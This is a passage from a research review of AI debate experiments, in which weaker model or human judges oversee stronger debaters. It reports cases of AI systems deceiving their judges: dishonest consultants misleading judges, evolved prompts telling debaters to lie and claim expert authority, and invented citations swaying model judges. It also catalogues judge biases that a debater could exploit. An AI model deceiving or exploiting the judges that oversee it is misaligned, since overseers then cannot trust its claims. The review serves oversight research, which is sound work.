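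Another test points the other way. In it, GPT-4-Turbo debaters could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, so on balance the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. This would count as exploitation if the cause was slick prose, but not if the arguments gave judges a false account of what the quotations meant.

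Verified quotations therefore did much to keep debate honest, and the same persuasive skill might have different effects where debaters have nothing comparable to cite. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence the judge can verify. They suggest simulators for mathematical debates and experimental data for physics, but tested neither.

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. The researchers read each of these transcripts and attributed 67% of the mistakes to the correct side's poor choice of quotations and 25% to an inattentive judge. They had no category for judges misled by style, although Michael and colleagues had used one, so any such mistakes would have been counted under another category.

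Pooling several people's verdicts on a question raised accuracy in debates from 88% to as much as 98%, which suggests that most mistakes were not caused by something in the question that misled everyone. But each person read a different transcript, so pooling could have corrected errors caused by a slick speech as well as those caused by careless reading. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo helped less, removing only 19% of its errors in debates. The rest were presumably consistent mistakes, whether from bias or from missing evidence.

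### Debaters trained to be honest

All the main experiments used models that had already been trained on human feedback, which tends to make them honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. If this training makes a model argue less forcefully for false answers, the judge's accuracy depends partly on the training, and would drop with a debater that argued just as forcefully for false answers as for true ones.

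In early trials, debaters with wrong answers often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. Giving them tips on deception made judges more accurate, because some debaters then admitted they were defending the wrong answer. The researchers therefore gave both sides the same prompt and chose prompts by win rate, since choosing by judge accuracy would have rewarded concessions. They also picked QuALITY partly because its long stories contain enough material for a plausible case on either side.

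Honesty training may well explain why the correct side started with an advantage, but it explains less well why that advantage grew. The preference model's scores varied more for speeches defending wrong answers, so best-of-N selection had more weak speeches to discard on that side. That should have reduced a handicap caused by low-effort arguments. In consultancy, selection did make the same models better at defending wrong answers.

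*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, though defending the opposite could lead to more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. On QuALITY, a strong debater that has read the story usually believes the correct answer, so this tendency would usually help the correct side. It would help the false answer when the model is confidently wrong.

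### Other tasks, the title and a replication

Before settling on debates about stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had all the information the debaters had. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. With GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging, debate did not improve on the judge working alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments for the setup to work. Kenton and colleagues later found no consistent benefit from best-of-N selection.

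Readers on an online forum objected that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* turns a result on one dataset into a general claim. One suggested changing "leads" to "led", worried that people working on AI governance might see only the title. Another thought the title was acceptable but the abstract overstated. Khan and colleagues agreed that hidden-passage debates are a narrow test and promised to qualify the abstract. In the abstract of the online version, last revised in July 2024, they name the dataset, QuALITY, and say that the judges differ from the debaters only in lacking the text. The abstract in the conference proceedings has neither qualification, and the title is unchanged.

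In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran part of the study using the original code, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and 40 questions. Judges were right 40% of the time without help and 82.5% of the time after a debate. In consultancy, they were right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant was honest, but only 13 times out of 40 when the consultant was dishonest. Fleming gives the consultancy average as 57.5%, but these counts average 65%. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore 17.5 points, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 32.

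Fleming's replication supports the finding that debate beats consultancy on these stories. It used no best-of-N selection, however, so it did not test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The dishonest consultants' success shows that a model trained to be honest can mislead another model most of the time when it has no opponent.

In the forum discussion, one of the original researchers predicted that human debaters who knew they were facing a model judge would try many strange adversarial strategies. The researcher would not have been surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

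## Weak models judging stronger debaters (Kenton et al., 2024, and Elasky et al., 2026)

When the judge can't see the story, a good debater helps simply by showing more of it. Khan and colleagues' early trials without hidden text went badly, so they left open whether debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine sets of questions, mostly with judges weaker than the debaters.

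### Nine tasks and four judges

In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. These tasks used QuALITY; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. In five "closed" tasks, the judge and debaters had the same information. These covered academic subjects, common misconceptions, artificial logic puzzles, grade-school mathematics and the GPQA questions without the explanation. The ninth task used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

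Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the results describe judges of that period. Debates lasted three rounds. The researchers limited each speech to 150 words, hoping to curb verbosity bias, but did not vary the limit.

Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. The harder test was whether it beat the judge answering alone:

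| Judge | Hidden text | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text directly. On the closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate produced only one marginal success between those two judges, which is weak evidence that it helps across a capability gap. The researchers suspect that chat models are better prepared to answer questions than to judge debates, because ordinary training contains far more question answering.

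Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning, which would mean these judges were more accurate when they deferred to the debaters.

The researchers also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient reading. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The researchers did not list a preference for length, tone or apparent authority among the causes.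 But Gemini Pro 1.5 was the strongest judge, and weaker judges may have been easier to sway.

### When the debater chooses its side

When sides are assigned, half of all consultants argue for a wrong answer, which a model would not normally do. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would choose itself. They built these from existing sessions. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept the consultancies where its assigned side matched its answer. In the debates, they treated the debater whose side matched that answer as the one that had chosen its side.

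Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions. A judge that agreed with every consultant would therefore be 84% accurate on the closed questions without weighing the arguments. The real judges behaved somewhat like this, finding consultants about equally convincing whether they had chosen the right or the wrong answer.

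In open debate, judges followed the model's wrong choices much less often than in open consultancy, and its right choices somewhat less often. Overall accuracy was no better, and on the hidden-text tasks it was worse. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model chooses correctly 84% of the time. A judge who follows a consultant 90% of the time, right or wrong, is 77% accurate. A judge of debates who follows right choices 80% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time catches five times as many of the model's mistakes but is only 75% accurate.

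A judge who approves the model's sincere mistakes will reinforce them in training. However, persuasion may not be why judges miss these mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge may have been likely to get them wrong anyway.

### Stronger debaters and speaking order

To test whether stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, the researchers computed Elo ratings for five debaters from single opening speeches. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters led the judge to more accurate verdicts. On the closed tasks, ratings and accuracy both varied little. The trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on judges needing the debaters for information.

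Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that models give higher ratings to text from their own family. If they are right, a debater could gain votes by writing like the judge, without offering better evidence.

To measure position bias, the researchers recorded how often each judge picked the first or second answer. Judges often favored one position, and the bias was larger in debate than in the other conditions. Running each question in both orders gave about the same average accuracy as randomizing the order once, which would be expected even with a large bias. A judge who is right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second averages 70% under either method. The result supports randomization as a way to measure average accuracy with fewer debates. The researchers generated new debates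 for the reversed order, so the wording changed along with the positions.

Letting the second debater read the first one's latest speech before replying didn't significantly change accuracy either, which is also what we would expect when sides are assigned at random.

### Two follow-ups in 2024

*Inference only debate experiments using math problems* repeated the capability-gap test on grade-school mathematics, with seven debaters and four judges. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. Some evidence also suggested that judges favored debaters from their own model family. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and both GPT judges ranked Llama2-7B last, but neither Llama judge did.

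The other follow-up, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, trained the judges. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible wrong answer. They trained each judge on 500 debates labeled with the correct answer. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without the debates. They tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 questions and averaged the results over the two speaking orders.

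| Judge | Blind | GPT-4o debates | GPT-4o debates, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Without this training, GPT-3.5 never beat the blind judge, whichever model was debating. This fits Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that models need to practise judging debates.

Training may have made the judges better at weighing arguments, or it may have taught them how GPT-4o sounds when it defends an answer it doesn't believe. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's training to be helpful and harmless may have weakened its arguments for answers it knew were false, a concern that also applies to Khan and colleagues' debaters. A judge who uses this weakness isn't being exploited, because it is real evidence about the correct answer. A commenter also worried that the trained judge did worse with other debaters simply because their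 speeches looked unfamiliar. Another attempt to train judges, using debaters of mixed skill, failed, and the researchers presume that the judges learned to ignore the debates.

### A proposer and a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave debaters even more choice over what to argue. One model, the proposer, writes an answer to a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is correct. Neither debater has to defend something it thinks is false, and both can win.

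Elasky et al. used 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid. A program can check the answers to both. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer but couldn't run the code.

Their main measure is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by endorsing every answer. The F1 score for correct answers is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of correct answers the judge endorses, b the number of wrong answers it endorses and c the number of correct answers it rejects. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2d/(2d + b + c), where d is the number of wrong answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of answers are correct and the judge endorses all answers, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is 0.378.

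The table gives each model's success rate when solving the problems alone, followed by debate's gain over open consultancy in percentage points. The accuracy gains come from a forum version, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Macro-F1 gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | +7.6 |
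| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The first three gains are statistically significant on both measures, and the last two are not. For those two pairings, the experiment could reliably detect macro-F1 gains only if they were at least about three to five points.

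Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study with human debaters, objected in the forum discussion that macro-F1 can favor debate merely because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Accuracy doesn't have this problem in the same form, and debate still scores higher on it, though by a smaller margin.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. The judge was originally instructed to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test. With a simpler prompt, the large Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, entirely because consultancy improved. Replacing the Qwen judge with a model as large as the debaters reduced the original gain to 3.3 points. On the Qwen code pairings, adding a second independent consultant didn't produce the same benefit as debate, so extra computation alone doesn't explain that benefit.

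### Endorsing wrong answers

Judges erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. These endorsements made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of pairing and format. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of all cases in which the judge endorsed a wrong answer was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy. Judges still rarely rejected correct answers.

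Consultants could make judges worse than they were with the answer alone. In mathematics experiments that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026, the judge in the large Qwen pairing had a macro-F1 of 0.641 when it saw only the answer, 0.535 after consultancy and 0.690 after debate. About two-thirds of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the consultant making the judge worse. For gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746 and the answer alone 0.750, so debate beat consultancy but did not improve on the judge working without arguments. In the transcripts the researchers read, consultancy led to false agreement far more often than debate did.

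Faulty labels can make a debate result look like judge hacking. In an earlier result on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, the judge endorsed 90% of failed programs after debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this mainly to bad tests and ambiguous instructions. In one task, the instructions described a range of dates that included both endpoints, so both debaters counted ten days from January 1 to January 10, but the test required nine. The judge endorsed the sensible answer and was marked wrong under the official label.

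Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions, and the critic's opening speech provided essentially all of the benefit. With rebuttals, the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, switched from rejecting to endorsing the answer 104 times and from endorsing to rejecting it only 28 times. These switches did not make it more accurate overall, which suggests that the extra speeches made it more inclined to endorse answers without helping it judge whether they were correct.

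### Whether the judge checked the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims. They distinguish claims that the judge verifies from testimony, which the judge accepts or repeats on the speaker's word. "This program fails when the input is zero" can be either, depending on whether the judge works through the program with zero.

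In one programming problem, the proposer's program accepted requests for trees that can't exist because it set the minimum for a certain total too low. Without a critic, the judge reworked the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic stated the true minimum, the judge derived it, built its own three-node example and found the error.

A gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity and endorsed an incorrect program with 99% confidence. The critic had pointed out that the proposer's program fails when the input is zero, though it mistakenly said that the program prints 0. The program prints 4, and the correct output is 1. The judge wrote in a verification table that the program has a special rule for zero, which it doesn't.

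To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work. These are the rates among verdicts that turned out to be correct:

| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
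| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling noise. For Qwen3-4B, the drop from 61% to 25% is also clear, but the 14-point difference between consultancy and full debate might be chance. No human checked the reliability of Claude's ratings, and a check that appears in a judge's written reasoning may not have determined its verdict. The effects of the two proposed conditions also can't be separated, because both conditions held in three of the five pairings and both failed in the other two.

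### Authority, deference or limited ability

Accepting a critic's testimony resembles authority bias, but it can also be sensible. If the critic is usually right, its opinion is evidence, and following it doesn't meet the definition of exploitation. The error rates published by Elasky and colleagues imply these accuracies:

| Debater / judge | Judge with answer only | Critic | Judge after debate |
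|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, a judge who copied the critic's stance without reading anything would have done about as well as the real judge, so we can't tell from the gains whether the judge was checking the critic or deferring to it. The experiment with a larger Qwen judge is also consistent with deference. Using the larger judge raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801 when the judge saw only the answer, but made little difference after debate (0.833 to 0.837).

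In the forum version, Elasky and colleagues lean toward this less flattering explanation. In the large Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They call the judge's behavior "likely just rubber stamping", even though it had instructions to verify the answer itself. That doesn't fit well with the 98% checking rate for the same pairing. A judge that always copied the critic would also be wrong every time the critic was wrong, and this one wasn't. The questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, particularly since both models come from the same family and may share blind spots.

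The likeliest explanation for why the gpt-oss judge checked so little in debates is that it used the critic's speech as a substitute for some of its own checking, and its accuracy stayed the same because the critic was about as reliable as the checks it skipped. Limited ability can't be the whole reason, because the judge did its own work in 82% of the reviewed consultancies. It also wasn't simply copying the critic, since that would have lowered its accuracy to 80%. Limited ability seems a better explanation for Qwen3-4B, which checked less even without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also report that the judges in the failing pairings made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

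None of this isolates authority bias, because the researchers didn't give the judge the same criticism from speakers labeled strong and weak, or rewrite a criticism in more technical language without changing its content. The closest thing to misleading expertise in their data is the fabricated code trace, in which a critic works through a correct program step by step, makes a mistake and announces a bug. Critics wrongly objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of the code cases, compared with less than 2% of the puzzle cases. The researchers suggest that a false trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program, whereas the puzzle examples make a false rule easier to expose.

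Letting judges check facts doesn't always make them more accurate, either. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a 70-billion-parameter judge was almost perfect even when it knew nothing about the subject of the debate and couldn't verify any facts. Allowing judges a few factual checks raised their failure rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. A judge that can make only a few checks may give too much weight to whatever it happens to verify.

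Michael also objected that Elasky and colleagues' design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. That freedom makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer, but it also means that the critic is normally trying to be right. A judge can safely defer to such a critic as long as the critic is more accurate than the judge. The same deference would be a weakness if the critic were rewarded for winning the judge's vote, but these experiments did not include such a critic.

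## Order, length and persuasive tone with model judges (2024 and 2025 studies)

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates between people. Both models favored debaters for being labeled B instead of A, which is never sensible, unlike following a critic who is usually right.

### Speaking order and labels

The debates came from debate.org, where one member argued for a proposition (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and other members voted on whose arguments were more convincing. These debates have no official correct answer, so accuracy means agreement with the vote. With the best choice of labels, GPT-3.5 agreed with the vote 82% of the time and GPT-4 86%. Two of the researchers judged 75 of the debates and agreed with the vote 77% and 79% of the time.

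The voters had sided with whoever spoke last in 68% of debates. Liu, Liu and He kept this pattern out of their measurements by building a sample of 1,300 debates in which the last speaker had won exactly half the time. They then varied the labels for the two sides and the order in which the final instruction listed those labels. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a side's chance of winning, calculated from the study's published counts. Ranges cover the different sets of labels.

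| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking last | 26–34 | 6–10 |
| Second place in the final instruction | 7–29 | 5–8 |
| Label "B" instead of "A" | 9 | 2 |
| Label "−1" instead of "1" | 40 | 12 |

The second row is an estimate, calculated by doubling the differences the researchers found. They compared a fixed listing with a shuffled one, and shuffling reverses the order in only about half the prompts.

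The speaking-order result is the least certain, because researchers can't reverse the order of a debate that has already been written. The last speaker can answer everything without being answered, so some of the swing may reflect better closing speeches rather than bias. But GPT-4's swing on the same debates was much smaller, so most of GPT-3.5's preference for the last speaker was probably bias.

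Changing the labels and listing order is a cleaner test because the speeches stay the same. These changes had the largest effects in a small second test, on 52 transcripts of staged public debates that were far longer than the debate.org exchanges. GPT-4 gave Con 49 of the 52 wins when Con was labeled B and listed second in the instruction, but two when Con was labeled A and listed first.

GPT-3.5 also had trouble when asked to name the loser instead of the winner. It was right only 38% of the time, which suggests that it often named the side it preferred anyway. In a pilot test, asking it to explain its evaluation before giving a verdict seemed to reduce the bias toward the second label, but the researchers suspect that the explanations only added a bias toward Pro that happened to cancel it.

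The members of debate.org were writing for human voters, so these results show that model judges have weaknesses a debater could exploit, but not that any debater has exploited them. Some would be hard to exploit because a debater normally can't choose its label or its place in the judge's instructions, and an experimenter can randomize both. Length and tone are more worrying because the debater controls them, but Liu, Liu and He didn't test either.

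### A neutral truth against a persuasive falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave only one side a persuasive style. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another, instructed to show no doubt, defended a false answer with forceful, emotional language. A third read both answers in random order and picked the one it considered correct.

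They repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten length limits, from 30 to 300 words. Each side gave one answer and had no chance to reply.

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted rate gives more weight to verdicts the judge is sure of. To calculate confidence, Agarwal and Khanna divide the judge's own rating, from 1 to 5, by 5 and multiply the result by the probability the judge assigns to its preferred answer when it has to choose between the two answers. That probability lies between 0.5 and 1. The weighted rate is the total confidence of the wrong verdicts divided by the total confidence of all verdicts.

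Here are five invented verdicts:

| Judge picks | Rating | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True answer | 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| False answer | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True answer | 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| False answer | 2 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Two of the five verdicts are wrong, so the override rate is 40%. The weighted rate is (0.90 + 0.22)/3.15, or 36%, because the judge had low confidence in one of the wrong verdicts. If its confidence in that verdict had been as high as in the other wrong one, the weighted rate would be 1.80/3.83, or 47%.

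The weighted rate does not measure a judge's overall confidence. A judge that is certain of every verdict gets the same score as one that is equally doubtful about all of them, if both make the same number of mistakes. The rate can also rise because the judge becomes less sure of its correct verdicts.

Agarwal and Khanna plot the weighted rates as curves without listing the values. For most models, the rate was lowest when the word limit on answers was 90 to 120. At higher limits, it climbed again for Mistral 7B, rose slightly for the Llama and Granite models, and stayed fairly low and steady for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Phi-4 still gave high confidence ratings when it was wrong. The Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave their wrong verdicts lower confidence ratings as the answers got longer.

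The researchers suggest that very short answers give the judge too little information, while long ones expose it to too many emotional cues. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test for verbosity bias, since both sides always had the same length limit. The neutral side was told to be concise, so the persuasive side may have used more of its limit. If so, the difference in length would have grown as the limit increased.

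A bigger problem is that only the false answers were argued persuasively. One question asked which Spanish club with "Real" in its name wore white and black and helped found the national league. The answer is Real Union, and the persuasive side argued for "the legendary club, Real Madrid!!" A small model with no knowledge of Real Union would probably choose Real Madrid even without the persuasive tone. The override rate counts this as persuasion defeating truth, but the error may instead come from the judge's lack of knowledge.

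The experiment did not test a persuasive true answer against a neutral false one. Suppose a judge picks the false answer 30% of the time in the original experiment. If the rate stays at 30% after the styles are swapped, tone made no difference and the judge was just wrong about those questions. If it falls to 10%, tone changed many verdicts. The experiment also did not test two neutral answers, which would show how often the judge errs without persuasion. Its override rates therefore give no estimate of the effect of tone.

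Using the same model in every role also makes the models hard to compare. Phi-4's low rate might mean it is a careful judge or it is bad at defending falsehoods. A judge may also share the debater's misconceptions or prefer writing that resembles its own. Agarwal and Khanna propose testing a different model as judge and giving the neutral side a rebuttal. The results are a poor guide to debate because the neutral side had no rebuttal and was also told not to be persuasive.

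### Evolving prompts that win

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used selection to find which styles of argument win debates. The study began with 35 short prompts telling a debater how to argue, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, sympathy, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates, the study dropped the worse half of each family, and a model wrote new prompts based on the rest. As a check on the method, the study dropped the best prompts from the inept family instead.

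The debates used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The debaters, judge and prompt writer were all Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters. The researchers controlled for position by having each debater argue both answers and speak both first and second. They asked debaters to use at most 150 words per speech to limit verbosity bias. The debaters' published instructions don't mention verified quotations, which Khan and colleagues had considered essential.

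Selection made the prompts more persuasive. Excluding the inept family, the evolved prompts averaged 132 Elo points more than the same number of prompts written without selection, which implies an expected win rate of 68% under the Elo formula.

In an example run with the smallest model, the rationality family led for most of the generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. The deception family's original prompts included "You lie", "You invent data" and "You overemphasize things like your qualifications". By the end, all five prompts in the published sample told the debater to present itself as a leading authority and stress that experts agreed with it. Their ratings ranged from 614 to 663, compared with 332 to 485 for the original five.

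This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing selection for authority bias. A debater's qualifications are not evidence of what happens in a science fiction story, so a judge swayed by them is being exploited. But the evidence comes from the prompts, and Reedi and colleagues did not test whether the boasts in the resulting speeches changed verdicts. The prompts also grew much longer as they evolved, which can improve a debater in other ways. The model writing the prompts may also tend to use this kind of language, in which case some of the drift toward it came from that model and not from the judge.

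The ratings of the families are weaker evidence about the styles they are named after. The authority family started from prompts such as "You're god" and "You're a member of freemasons", and the emotional family from "You are a serial killer". A poor rating for either family might only reflect its strange starting prompts.

### Persuasion against truth as the goal

Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts for helping the judge. These competed in pairs, and a pair scored well if the judge picked the correct answer. The researchers compared the two goals by the generalization gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new questions. These are the gaps in percentage points for the smallest and largest sets of questions:

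| Model size | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32B | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72B | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

They conclude that pressure to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions, and report that persuasion often matched or beat truth in accuracy on those questions. The headline figure, a gap 13.9 points smaller, comes from the 7B model with three questions. Prompts chosen because they get three known answers right will fit those answers too closely. With 100 questions, the differences shrink to about 0.5 to 3 points, and one favors truth.

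A prompt that does equally badly on old and new questions has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't mean high accuracy. The gap of −7.1 means accuracy was higher on the new questions, most likely because they were easier. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't account for luck in which questions ended up in each set.

The two versions differed in more than their goal. The model writing prompts for persuasion worked on one prompt at a time, while the model writing for truth worked on pairs and had instructions to make debates more truth-seeking. The persuasion version's instructions also required the model to explain why its prompts would "achieve the most truthful answer possible", wording apparently left over from the other version.

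Like Khan and colleagues, Reedi and colleagues found that judge accuracy rises with persuasiveness. Across prompts evolved for persuasion, Elo rating correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on new questions. That result comes from the 7B model and ten questions, and it includes the inept family, whose prompts tell debaters to argue badly. A few very weak debaters can produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy are only loosely related among the good ones. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

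### Model judges in 2026

GPT-3.5 and the small open models are weak by current standards, so newer judges might not share their biases. Newer studies test for the same biases, though mostly with pairs of ordinary answers rather than debates.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of this, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 4 points, GPT-5.4 by 8 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. The Qwen model gave nearly the same verdicts every time it repeated the test, so consistency does not show that a judge is unbiased.

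Swapping the order of the answers changed a typical judge's verdict on 9% of items in an easier benchmark and 17% in a harder one, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder one. This is a concern for debate because it is meant for questions the judge finds hard.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* tested padding on five of the same models and found a very different result. The first two columns of results in the table come from Norman and colleagues, and the last two from *Judging the Judges*. A preference is the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

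| Judge | Distance from 50% for first answer | Length correlation | Preference for padding | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 points | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 points | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 points | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

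The padding test is the better measure of verbosity bias, because Norman and colleagues used existing answers, which differ in more than length. A good judge should probably favor the longer of two such answers somewhat more often, so their near-zero correlation may reflect a problem with the measure. They switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may also have affected the results. They caution against treating verbosity bias as solved.

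The two studies also differ on position bias. *Judging the Judges* found almost none, even in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its test used identical answers and let the judge declare a tie. A judge that declares a tie between identical answers could still favor the first answer when it has to choose between two different ones.

Formatting had the largest effect in *Judging the Judges*. The formatted answers used headings, lists and similar markup, and the others gave the same content in plain prose. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o did so at least 73% of the time. Debate experiments rarely control for this, though they could easily do so by stripping the formatting from both speeches.

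### Fabricated citations

Authority remains a weakness in at least some of these newer models. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, rewrote answers from TruthfulQA in two ways. In one test, the false answer was assertive and the true one hesitant. In the other, the false answer cited invented studies and institutions while the true one stayed plain. These are the shares of true answers the judges picked:

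| Judge | Assertive false answer | False answer with invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 71% | 83% |
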